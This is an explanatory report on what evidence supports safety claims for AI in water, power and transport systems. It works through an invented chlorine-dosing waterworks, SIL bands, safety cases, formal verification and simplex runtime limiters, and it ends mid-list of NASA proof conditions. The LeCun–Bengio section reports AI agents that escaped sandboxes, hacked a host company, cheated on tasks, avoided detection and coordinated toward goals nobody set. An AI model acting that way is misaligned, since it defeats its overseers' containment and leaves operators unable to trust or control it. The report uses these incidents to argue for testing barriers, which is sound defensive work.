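# Evidence needed to justify safety claims for AI systems in public infrastructure

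## Stating a safety claim that can be checked

A safety claim is a statement that a named system will not cause a named harm more often than a stated rate, under stated conditions. Engineers have long made such claims about railway signals, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Artificial intelligence now helps run parts of the water supply, the power grid and the transport network, and its developers and vendors sometimes promise more loosely that a system is inherently safe because of its design, or that it cannot go rogue. A utility's engineers or its regulator have to judge these promises, but they cannot do so as the promises are worded, because neither names an event to look for.

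### Where AI sits in public infrastructure

Public services run on operational technology, meaning the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that run physical processes, as opposed to the office computers that handle bills and email. Engineers commonly describe it with the Purdue Model, which divides systems into levels 0 to 5. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, use the model in guidance on AI that they wrote with seven partner agencies. Level 0 holds field devices such as chlorine probes, valves and pumps. Level 1 holds the local controllers that regulate a process automatically. At level 2, operators supervise a process or a line from screens, and at level 3, staff oversee the whole site, including its archive of measurements and its maintenance schedule. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. According to the agencies, predictive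 machine-learning models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, while large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

For safety, the level matters less than what happens to the AI system's output. The mildest use is forecasting. RAND, the American research organisation, describes grid operators who use AI to predict swings in electricity supply and demand. Advice goes further. A model at a water company might read years of pump records and recommend a service next week, and an engineer decides whether to order it. Under direct control, the output takes effect without a human decision, as when a system changes the timing of traffic signals by itself. These uses can overlap. Advice becomes close to direct control when an operator has no time to weigh it and merely passes it on. This could happen on a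 grid, which RAND describes as operating by the second, much faster than human operators can respond.

The agencies tell infrastructure owners to limit direct control by AI where no human is in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

### An invented waterworks

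A hypothetical waterworks takes in river water and disinfects it with chlorine. All the figures given for it are invented. The learned component is an AI controller that sets the chlorine dose from minute to minute, which puts it at level 1. A safety limiter, which is simpler and built separately, monitors the process. Near a limit, it overrides the AI controller and hands dosing to a conventional backup controller that the staff already trust. The event to avoid is a harmful overdose, meaning that water leaves the works with enough chlorine in it to hurt the people who drink it.

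The waterworks needs a backup controller because undosed water can carry disease, so the limiter cannot simply shut off the chlorine. A stopped train is usually safe, but a waterworks that stops dosing replaces one danger with another. Because the system controls dosing directly without a human in the loop, which is the arrangement that worries the agencies, the owner would need much more than a vendor's assurance.

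### Hazard, failure and reliability

For the waterworks, a hazard means a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as too much chlorine in the water supply. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, uses the word in the same way. Functional safety engineers often use it differently. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), a Norwegian university text, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, which would make the chlorine itself the hazard and the overdose a "hazardous event". Anyone comparing two suppliers' documents should check which meaning each supplier uses.

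A component fails when it stops doing what its specification requires. Reliability is the probability that it will keep meeting that specification for a given time under given conditions. Neither definition involves harm. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk, and functional safety is the part of it that depends on equipment that has to act. A guide to IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, gives the example of a sensor in the windings of an electric motor that cuts the power before they overheat (IEC, 2004). Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it does not have to detect or do anything. The waterworks' limiter provides functional safety, as the sensor does.

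Confusing reliability with safety is a serious mistake in this field, because a system can be unsafe even when every part is reliable. Suppose an older, conventional controller at the waterworks doses chlorine in proportion to the flow metered at the intake. One day the maintenance crew opens a bypass that diverts half the water after the meter but before the dosing point. The meter is accurate, the controller follows its specification, and the pump delivers the amount of chlorine the controller sets. But the remaining water gets twice the intended dose, because whoever wrote the specification had not thought of the bypass.

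*Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (2019) notes that a reliable system can be unsafe and a safe system can be unreliable. For example, a driverless train that stops at every brief interruption in its radio link would be late every day but might never hurt anyone.

System safety, a school of engineering associated with Nancy Leveson of MIT, focuses on accidents like the one with the bypass. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026), from the same tradition, traces some accidents to unsafe interactions between working components. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes Leveson as saying that nearly all the serious accidents involving software over some twenty years came from flaws in the requirements rather than coding errors.

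IEC (2022), in an overview of its standard, cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical and petroleum plants and machinery. The primary cause was the specification in 44 per cent of incidents, changes after commissioning in 20 per cent, and design and implementation in 15 per cent. This small sample of industrial incidents cannot give a rate for AI systems, but it suggests that a supplier who has only shown that the software meets its specification has not addressed the most common cause, which is a problem in the specification itself.

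RAND's researchers found something similar on a larger scale when they ran thousands of simulations of a power grid. As they gave AI to more of the grid's operators, overall performance began to decline. The operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand what the others were doing. This was a simulation, and a decline in performance is not the same as an accident, but the decline did not require anything to break.

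An AI model's test scores are not enough to establish safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the International AI Safety Report, treats reliability as something analysts can study in the model alone and safety as a property of the wider system. On this view, a good enough surrounding system may guarantee safety even when the AI's outputs are unreliable. The waterworks relies on the same idea, but "guarantee" is too strong because the limiter can also fail.

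### Why "inherently safe" and "cannot go rogue" cannot be checked

In engineering, inherent safety means removing a hazard, or the physical means to cause it, rather than controlling it. The IEC guide says such design is of "primary importance" and treats functional safety as one method among others. If the works had a dosing pump too small to deliver a harmful amount of chlorine whatever the software did, an inspector could confirm this in an afternoon by comparing the pump's capacity with the lowest water flow. The claim would cover only overdoses, though, and the pump might still underdose the water when the river is dirtiest.

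When a vendor claims that an AI system as a whole is safe because of its design, but doesn't name the hazard that the design removes, an inspector has nothing to measure. Vendors make this claim about several quite different kinds of design.

The claim "cannot go rogue" also leaves out harm that an AI system causes while acting within its authority. For an engineer's purposes, rogue behaviour is action outside the authority that the system's operators gave it, whatever the cause and without implying intent. Nobody can check for it until somebody has written that authority down. The AI controller at the works has authority over the chlorine dose, so it could poison a town by setting the wrong dose without exceeding its authority. A proof that the controller never goes rogue would therefore not show that it never sets a dangerous dose.

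Both phrases also imply a rate of zero. Trouble-free running, however long, can show only that the rate is probably low. Even for equipment whose sole job is safety, the draft third edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), allows no claim better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands for a single system, or one in a billion hours if the system works continuously. The draft presents these limits as what engineers can currently achieve in relatively complex systems, including programmable electronics, and allows that simpler systems may do better. A vendor who says that an AI system cannot cause harm is therefore claiming more for it than the standard would let a manufacturer claim for a programmable emergency shutdown system.

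### The seven parts of a claim

A claim becomes checkable when it specifies seven things. For the waterworks, the owner might fill them in like this.

| Part | The waterworks' claim |
|---|---|
| System version | Release 1.0 of the AI controller, with the limiter, backup controller, sensors and dosing pump now installed |
| Hazard | Chlorine in the water leaving the works above the level that harms people who drink it |
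| Operating conditions | River water within the range covered by the training data; all water passing the dosing point; chlorine probes in calibration |
| Authority given to the AI | It sets the chlorine dose; it cannot alter the limiter, its own software or any other equipment |
| Tolerable rate | At most one harmful overdose per million hours |
| Confidence | 95 per cent |
| Period of validity | One year, or until anyone changes a listed part or the treatment process |

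A real claim would need a chlorine concentration and a duration in the hazard row, and ranges for temperature, flow and turbidity (cloudiness) under operating conditions. The bypass shows why a claim needs to state its operating conditions. When the bypass is open, some water misses the dosing point, so the claim no longer applies and gives the staff no assurance. Someone has to notice this and switch to the backup controller.

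The version covers more than the AI model because safety depends on the whole system. Retraining the model or switching to a different make of probe results in a different system.

Someone has to choose the tolerable rate, because measurement cannot determine it. Lundteigen notes that risk cannot be zero and that authorities, companies or society set the criteria for what is acceptable, depending on the sector. A million hours is about 114 years. If overdoses occur at a rate of one per million hours, a single works has just under a 1 per cent chance of an overdose in any given year, and about a 23 per cent chance over thirty years. A supplier with the same system at a hundred works should expect an overdose at one of them about every fourteen months. It is fair to ask the people downstream whether they would accept that risk, and stating the rate as a number makes it possible to ask them.

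The rate is how often the overdose happens, and the confidence is how strong the evidence for that rate is. By claiming 95 per cent confidence, the owner means that if overdoses were more frequent than one per million hours, evidence this favourable would turn up at most 5 per cent of the time. Two suppliers can quote the same rate, one after a fortnight's trial and the other after years of operation across many sites, and their claims will look the same unless they also state the confidence.

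The claim needs an expiry date because the conditions it describes change. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI models can lose accuracy when they receive data that their training did not represent, and that changes to a process can also affect them. For example, farming upstream can change the river water that a treatment works takes in, so last year's evidence can become outdated even if nobody changes the software.

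### The safety case: claim, argument, evidence

A claim with all seven parts still needs a safety case to support it. A safety case is a document that sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts how the United Kingdom formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and how makers of cars, medical systems and now frontier AI models have adopted them. The draft of IEC 61508 also mentions a safety case as one way to demonstrate conformity.

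A safety case has three layers. The claim is at the top, the evidence is at the bottom, and the argument between them explains why the evidence supports the claim. The argument is the layer that people leave out, sometimes even in published AI safety cases. The argument for the waterworks is as follows.

A harmful overdose requires two things to happen together. First the AI controller must produce a dangerous demand, an occasion on which it would cause the hazard unless the limiter acted. Then the limiter must fail to act correctly on that demand. The share of dangerous demands on which it fails is its probability of failure on demand. The designers allow the AI controller at most one dangerous demand per 10,000 hours, and the limiter at most one failure in 100 demands. Multiplying gives the rate of overdoses:

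1/10,000 per hour × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 per hour

That meets the target with no margin. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a help page from a maker of industrial controls, reproduces the IEC text that gives the standard formula, hazard rate equals demand rate times average probability of failure on demand. The formula holds only if the protection is adequately independent of the equipment and the control system that it protects against. Suppose the AI controller and the limiter both read the same chlorine probe, and the probe starts to read low. The AI controller raises the dose to compensate, and the limiter does not intervene because it gets the same false reading. The limiter fails every time on that kind of demand, so the 1 in 100 figure no longer applies. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one fault that defeats two protections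 that were assumed to be independent.

The owner therefore has to collect evidence on how often the AI controller produces dangerous demands and how often the limiter fails to catch them, and evidence that the two do not fail together. Without the argument, the third item would be easy to forget. One reason to build the works this way is that both rates can be measured in practice. Nobody can watch one plant for a million hours, but 10,000 hours is about fourteen months, and a technician can test a limiter with hundreds of demands on a test bench.

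At this stage the figures are requirements. The design would meet the target if the AI controller and the limiter each met their share, but nobody has yet shown that either does.

Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should begin with development and continue until the system is retired. They criticise much recent work on AI safety cases for starting too late, with tests of a finished model. They contrast this with aerospace, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the case. For the waterworks, the safety case should therefore record the decision to give the limiter its own probe and the reason for it, so that a later engineer who wants to save money on probes knows why there is a second one.

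### Safety integrity levels

A safety function has two specifications, one for what it must do and one for how dependably it must do it, which is called its integrity. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the most demanding. The IEC guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The safety function must stop the blade within one second of somebody lifting the cover by 5 millimetres, and the required integrity is SIL 2. The waterworks' limiter must hand over to the backup controller before the chlorine reaches a harmful level, and the required integrity is the 1 in 100.

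The standard measures integrity in two ways. If a function faces less than one demand a year on average, what counts is how often it fails when needed. If it faces demands more often, or works all the time, what counts is dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen gives the bands:

| Level | On demand (less than one demand a year): probability of failure | Frequent demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
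|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

A function that sits exactly on a boundary belongs to the lower level. The limiter, at 1 in 100, is therefore at the top of SIL 1, and any improvement would take it into SIL 2. The AI controller is allowed one dangerous demand per 10,000 hours, which is ten times the upper limit for SIL 1 in the continuous column. The designers require the learned component only to keep its dangerous demands rare enough for the limiter to handle, not to be a safety system itself.

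One dangerous demand per 10,000 hours comes to about 0.88 a year, just under the limit of one a year for the on-demand column. If the AI controller drifted and produced 15 per cent more dangerous demands, the limiter would exceed that limit and move to the other column, and its engineers would have to show a rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. An assessor should ask how close a system is to the limit before accepting a SIL figure for its protection.

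Vendors often quote SILs, but a SIL applies to a whole safety function rather than a product. The function runs from the sensor through the logic to the final actuator and includes any critical action by an operator. Third parties do certify individual components, but a certified controller wired to a fouled probe does not make a SIL 2 function. It also helps to ask for the risk reduction figure behind the label, because the label can be wrong. One of the IEC's own slides puts a risk reduction of 80 times in the SIL 2 band, while the table on the same slide puts it in SIL 1.

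The other misreading is that somebody measured the failure rate. Engineers can estimate from failure records how often hardware wears out at random. Systematic failures come from mistakes in a specification, in software or in maintenance, and they recur whenever the same circumstances do. IEC 61508 states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but it allows a manufacturer who has met all its requirements to treat the target as achieved. Lundteigen accordingly describes the SIL as a way to set how much effort goes into architecture, software, procedures and tools. This convention is reasonable and has decades of practice behind it for conventional equipment. It fits a learned component less well, because a trained model does not wear out and its errors are mostly systematic. The practice behind the convention also developed around software that people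 wrote line by line from a specification.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 distinguishes three classes of AI software. It applies on its own to class I, and to class II together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate specification on AI and functional safety. For class III, it can be applied to the hardware that runs the software but not to the software itself. Part of ISO/IEC TS 22440 was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. The final vote on the first part of the new edition of IEC 61508 is due to close on 13 November 2026, according to the listing for IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, a supplier who cites IEC 61508 for an AI system is citing the 2010 edition.

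## Examining a claim that the design is inherently safe

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, developed the modern idea of inherent safety after the Flixborough disaster of 1974, in which a cloud of leaking cyclohexane exploded and killed 28 people. In his best-known paper, *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak* (1978), he urged companies to keep smaller stocks of dangerous material, or to use something safer, before spending money on controlling it. At the waterworks, a smaller chlorine tank would limit how much chlorine could reach the water, and removing the bypass pipe would rule out the double dose it caused.

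A small dosing pump is the clearest case, because the chlorine concentration is the pump's output divided by the flow of water. Suppose that the harmful level is 5 milligrams per litre, and that the water needs a dose of 3 when the river is at its highest and dirtiest. These figures, like the others for the works, are invented.

| Pump at full output | Lowest flow, 100 cubic metres an hour | Highest flow, 400 cubic metres an hour |
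|---|---|---|
| Small pump, 400 grams an hour | 4 mg per litre | 1 mg per litre |
| Large pump, 1,200 grams an hour | 12 mg per litre | 3 mg per litre |

With the small pump, the AI controller cannot cause an overdose at any normal flow, even if it is faulty or an attacker has taken it over. This depends on the bypass staying closed at the lowest flow. If somebody opens it then, only 50 cubic metres an hour pass the dosing point and the concentration reaches 8. When the river is in flood, the small pump delivers only a third of the disinfectant the water needs. The works therefore has the large pump, which brings back the overdose hazard, so it needs a safety limiter.

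Vendors describe at least five other kinds of design as inherently safe. For each, a buyer can ask what the design makes impossible and under what conditions.

### Withheld authority

The simplest of these designs gives an AI system data but no means of acting on the plant. A data diode does this in hardware, with a light source on the plant's side of an optical fibre and a light sensor on the other, so measurements can leave but nothing can come back. Utilities have used data diodes for years. Read-only accounts and sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, are meant to do the same in software.

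A diode prevents the AI system from sending a command over that link. If no other link exists, the system cannot change the chlorine dose by itself. This comes close to what Kletz meant by inherently safe, because the physical means are absent. But an inspector has to look for other links, such as a supplier's remote maintenance connection or a laptop that staff plug in on both sides. The diode also can't prevent an overdose if the AI recommends too much chlorine and a busy operator types in that dose.

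Software barriers deserve more suspicion than physical ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they were supposed to be confined to sandboxes. A buyer should therefore ask whether a barrier is a missing physical connection or only a software setting, which can be wrong and which somebody can change.

The AI controller's job is to set the dose, so the waterworks must give it that authority. The waterworks can withhold all other authority, as the claim requires. A physical write-protect switch on the limiter would make part of this restriction easy to inspect.

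### Guardrails built into the planner

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposes a design for AI that has to act. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a set of lecture slides, describes the aim as a system that is controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Most current chatbots learn acceptable behaviour through fine-tuning, which is further training, and nobody can read the resulting rules out of the model. In LeCun's design, engineers write the safety terms separately and the system cannot change them.

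At the waterworks, a perception module would estimate the current state of the water from the sensors. A world model, a learned model of how the plant responds to actions, would predict the effect of each possible sequence of doses over the next hour. A task cost would measure how far each prediction is from the desired chlorine level, and a guardrail cost would penalize any predicted state near the harmful one. The planner would look for the sequence with the lowest total cost. LeCun says this is identical to model predictive control, a method that refineries and chemical plants have used for decades. Such controllers usually carry out only the first step of the plan, then plan again from new measurements.

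At best, the design guarantees that the chosen plan is safe according to the world model. Even that depends on how strict the guardrail is. Suppose the river turns dirty. A moderate dose leaves some germs alive, which adds a 10-point task penalty and no guardrail penalty. A harmful dose kills them all but adds a 6-point guardrail penalty. A planner that minimizes the total penalty picks the harmful dose, because 6 is less than 10. Engineers can avoid this by making the guardrail an absolute limit, but then they have to decide what the planner does when no dose meets every limit.

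An absolute limit also fails if the world model is wrong. If the model has no information about the bypass, it predicts 4 milligrams per litre while the water contains 8. LeCun's slides include planning for the worst case, but this helps only if the model includes an open bypass as a possible case.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains that sensors give noisy and partial information, so a world model should learn an abstract representation that leaves out the details it cannot predict. That is sensible for predicting a video, but a safety claim also needs evidence that the model has not left out the detail that matters, and that the guardrail can still read the chlorine level correctly from the representation.

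The learned version is at the research stage. In 2025 researchers at Meta, where LeCun then worked, used a learned world model called V-JEPA 2 to plan how robot arms would pick up and place objects. The planner's cost function measured the distance to a picture of the goal, so the experiment did not test guardrail costs. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion to develop world models. A vendor that cites LeCun's design in a safety claim for a water plant today would need to supply nearly all the evidence from its own system.

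### Systems that predict but pursue no goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI agent must have intelligence, goals and the means to act to be dangerous. It contains the original proposal for Scientist AI, a system that would have intelligence but no goals, and limited means to act. Yoshua Bengio, who proposes this design, leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal.

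*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor on text that is mostly recorded as claims somebody made, rather than as facts. The predictor learns to estimate the probability that each claim is true. Training rewards it only for explaining a fixed set of data, never for what happens after it answers, so it has no direct incentive to use its answers to influence the world. Separate code takes any actions. That code withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of a named harm too much compared with withholding it.

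The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the named harm by more than a set amount even behind this guardrail:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The researchers sort all possible predictors into bands by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

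The proof takes a few lines given these two quantities, so the whole case depends on both being small. Bengio and colleagues say neither can be directly computed in practice. They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. Their example is a chatbot that damages the mental health of 100 users through 100 wrongly approved replies to each. If 1 per cent of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, 1 in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. They call the figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

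A chlorine overdose is a different kind of harm, because a single wrong number can cause it. The same arithmetic with one error gives 1 in 100. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio said the protection covers only what a neural network with random settings could not achieve except by extraordinary luck. That is reassuring about a plot to escape human control, but a network with random settings could poison the water on its first morning if it were connected to the large pump.

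The guarantee also does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which is true at the waterworks only if the backup controller takes over. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where withholding an answer carries risk need a separate analysis.

Their paper gives requirements for a system but does not present one. In the interview, Bengio said that early versions would probably not meet all the mathematical conditions. The paper is not a safety case in the engineering sense, because it covers no particular use or setting, although LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls it a "formal safety case". *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), an outside criticism of using the predictor as a filter, argues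 that a Scientist AI could not reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI.

### Where LeCun and Bengio disagree

The two men interpret the AI incidents of 2026 in opposite ways. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun told *Fortune* he had "zero concerns" about them. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes and called the incidents "totally preventable".

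Three weeks earlier, Bengio had written in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that the agents escaped their containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified". He calls this misalignment, the researchers' term for AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended. In his April interview, he had traced such goals to training. He said that models that learn to imitate people pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding models for results teaches them to pursue things nobody asked for.

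Both accounts could be partly right. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox to get a better score is pursuing the task it was given, which LeCun emphasises, but by means that nobody authorised, which Bengio emphasises. The right fix depends on which account is more accurate. If LeCun's is, competent security engineering should be enough. But on Bengio's account, agents may keep looking for ways out, and a barrier that stops accidents may not stop a capable system that is searching for a gap.

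Despite their quarrel, LeCun and Bengio both want safety to come from the design rather than from patches to a finished model. Both are also wary of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for outcomes. LeCun would use it only when planning fails to give the predicted result, and Bengio rules it out for his predictor. But LeCun would give the machine explicit goals and constrain them with guardrails, while Bengio would start with a predictor that has no goals and build any agent around it later.

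A utility does not have to decide who is right about the cause, because in both accounts the agents acted outside their authority, which is rogue behaviour in the engineering sense. Before connecting an AI agent to its network, a utility should test the barriers on the assumption that the agent will try to get past them. If LeCun is right, the utility will have spent some extra money on security testing. The AI controller at the works is a much simpler machine than the agents in these incidents. It turns a few sensor readings into a dose, and the more pressing worry is that the dose will be wrong.

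### Proof against a world model and a specification

A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence of safety than a well-meant design. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

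For the waterworks, the model would contain equations for flow, mixing and the decay of chlorine, with a range for each uncertain quantity. The specification would require chlorine leaving the works to stay below 5 milligrams per litre. A successful proof would cover every state within the ranges, including combinations that no tester would think to try. Testing cannot cover every state because the system has too many possible inputs.

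Researchers have proved safety properties of small neural networks. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) examined experimental networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, for a system that warns unmanned aircraft of collisions. It proved that most of the networks would not report the way clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. The full framework, with a rich world model and a capable general-purpose AI, remains a proposal. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million in 2024 for a programme to develop it.

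Critics question whether the world model is accurate. If the model leaves out the bypass, the proof gives no assurance when the bypass is open. Supporters can reply that a model may include uncertainty, and that staff can compare its predictions with live measurements and switch to the backup controller when the two disagree. This is a good reply for a pipe full of water, where the equations are well established and the probes are cheap. But the guarantee then depends on staff noticing the disagreement in time, and on probes that may share a fault with the controller.

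The specification can be incomplete too. Bengio co-authored the paper, but he told 80,000 Hours that it is "essentially impossible" to define harm by formula where people and society are involved. His Scientist AI would instead work from a description in ordinary language and become more cautious when the description is ambiguous. The objection is much weaker for chlorine, because its concentration can be specified as a number. But a controller that never doses at all could still be proved never to overdose. The owner needs to specify a lower limit as well as an upper one, and then check what other hazards the specification leaves out.

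Scale is the hardest objection to answer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that the safety of neural networks is difficult to prove because they are highly non-linear models of often chaotic processes, such as human behaviour. Large language models have billions of adjustable numbers, far more than the networks in Katz's study. Engineers could leave the large model unproved, have it design a small controller, and verify the controller. They could also have AI search for the proof, since a simple program can check a proof however hard it was to find. Neither approach has yet produced a verified general-purpose AI, but a waterworks doesn't need one, and its owner can insist on a controller small enough to verify.

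### Models with physics or rules built in

Some vendors say that their model obeys the laws of physics. In the common form, a physics-informed neural network, training penalises the model for two kinds of error:

total error = error against the data + weight × error against the equations

For chlorine, the equation might require that whatever enters a pipe either leaves it or decays inside it. Training is meant to reduce the error in the equation at a sample of points, but it does not ensure that the error is zero everywhere. Other designs compute their output so that the equation always holds. This guarantees that the output is consistent with the equation, but not that the chlorine level is safe, because the equation can hold for water with 12 milligrams of chlorine per litre as well as for water with 3.

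Neuro-symbolic systems combine a learned component with written rules. A network might classify the river water as clean or dirty from several sensors, and a rule might then limit the dose for each class. An inspector can read the rule and prove that the software applies it. But that proof does not cover the classification, so if the network mistakes clean water for dirty, the system will apply the wrong limit.

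A vendor's performance guarantee may be an average error on test data or a limit that holds for every input in a stated range. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke and colleagues (2020) studied neural networks that predict the cheapest way to run a grid's power stations, using simulated grids with up to 300 connection points. By solving an optimisation problem, they proved a limit on how badly each neural network could break the grid's constraints. This limit was up to ten times larger than the worst violation found by testing on sampled inputs.

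The worst cases lay at the edges of the range of training inputs. Training the networks on a wider range than they would face in use made the worst case less severe. An owner could do the same by having a chlorine controller trained on dirtier and cleaner water than the river is expected to supply. The study used simplified grid equations, so its limits apply to those equations rather than to a working grid.

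### Does Rice's theorem rule out verified safety?

Some people argue that a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 makes all such proofs hopeless. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem covers properties such as "never orders an overdose".

Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it will ever order an overdose. Someone could then take any program, disconnect it from the pump, and add a final instruction that orders an overdose. The new program would order an overdose exactly when the original finishes running. The checker would therefore reveal whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing's 1936 work shows that no procedure can do that.

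Rice's theorem is correct, but it doesn't rule out the proof an owner needs. That proof concerns only one controller, and the designers can choose a controller that makes it easy. Suppose the software sends the pump either the network's output or 400 grams an hour, whichever is smaller. A programmer can prove in a few lines that the command never exceeds 400, without knowing anything about the network. This limit imitates the small pump in software, but it is weaker because it also relies on the computer working and on nobody editing the code.

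Many neural networks are also easier to check than the arbitrary programs the theorem covers. A network of fixed size with no loops always finishes, and its digital sensors can send only a finite number of different readings, so in principle somebody could try them all. Five 16-bit sensors have about 1.2 million billion billion combinations of readings, which would take some 38 million years to check at a billion a second. Proof tools avoid this by reasoning about whole ranges of readings at once, though Katz and colleagues showed that even then the work can grow very fast with the size of the network. The obstacle is computing time, which a smaller network reduces.

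In *Machines That Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They conclude that designers should build systems from parts already proved to be aligned, instead of checking an arbitrary model afterwards.

Rice's theorem does count against a vendor's claim to have a tool that can correctly certify any AI agent. Such a tool must sometimes be wrong, fail to answer, or reject programs that are safe. Rejecting safe programs is often acceptable in engineering, since a supplier can redesign a rejected controller. The theorem also matters for systems that write and run their own code, because a proof about the current program does not automatically cover programs the system writes later. The waterworks avoids that problem by not allowing its AI controller to change its own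 software.

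## Checking a safety limiter around an AI controller

An owner who cannot prove that an AI controller always chooses a safe dose may still be able to prove that a simpler device will take over in time. This takes much less work because the proof depends on a few thresholds and delays rather than on the inner workings of a neural network. The general approach is runtime assurance, in which a system checks its own behaviour while it runs and acts when a check fails. The waterworks uses the most common form, the simplex architecture.

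### How the simplex architecture works

A simplex system has four parts. The untrusted controller, here the AI controller, normally runs the process because it does so better or more cheaply than the trusted backup controller, which is ready to take over. A monitor checks the state of the process at regular intervals, and a switch determines which controller's commands reach the equipment. The safety limiter at the works consists of the monitor and the switch.

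At each check, the monitor tests whether the latest readings meet a condition set by the designers. If they do, the AI controller keeps control until the next check. Otherwise, the switch hands control to the backup controller, which moves the process away from the limit. The condition must fail well before the process becomes dangerous. Valves take time to close and water already in a pipe keeps moving, so a limiter that switched only at a harmful chlorine level would act too late.

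Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described the architecture in 1998 as a way to upgrade a control system safely while it was running. Engineers could try a new controller on live equipment, and a trusted one would take over if the new one misbehaved. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists later uses in computer security, robotics and systems that contain deep learning. A neural network poses much the same problem as an untried upgrade, since it may perform better but nobody can vouch for its safety.

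Aviation has a standard for this approach, ASTM International's F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems more generally. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for complex functions, including those whose developers did not follow traditional aerospace processes. The monitor, the switch and the backup must still meet whatever level of design assurance the safety assessment sets, so a developer can reduce the work on the AI only by putting that work into these parts instead. A water company can't certify anything under an aviation standard, but it faces the same trade-off.

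NASA issued preliminary recommendations on runtime assurance in 2023, and Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests in which onboard runtime assurance software detected hazards and commanded manoeuvres to avoid them. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, has sponsored related research. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) studied a hypothetical system that uses cameras to steer an aircraft to the middle of the runway after touchdown. They concluded that analysing an AI model in isolation is not enough for safety-critical aircraft. Their report is not FAA policy.

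### The NASA proof rule

In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (2024), Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center set out what someone has to prove about a simplex system. They proved the general rule once, using software that checks every step of a proof. An engineer applying the rule to a particular system needs to establish three conditions.

The rule uses six symbols. S is the safety property, such as "the tank has not overflowed". M is the condition the monitor checks, and the AI keeps control only while M holds. G describes states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. The Greek letter τ is the longest time between checks, α is the process under the AI's control, and β is the process under the backup's control. The conditions are:

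1. The system starts safe, and either M or G holds at the start.
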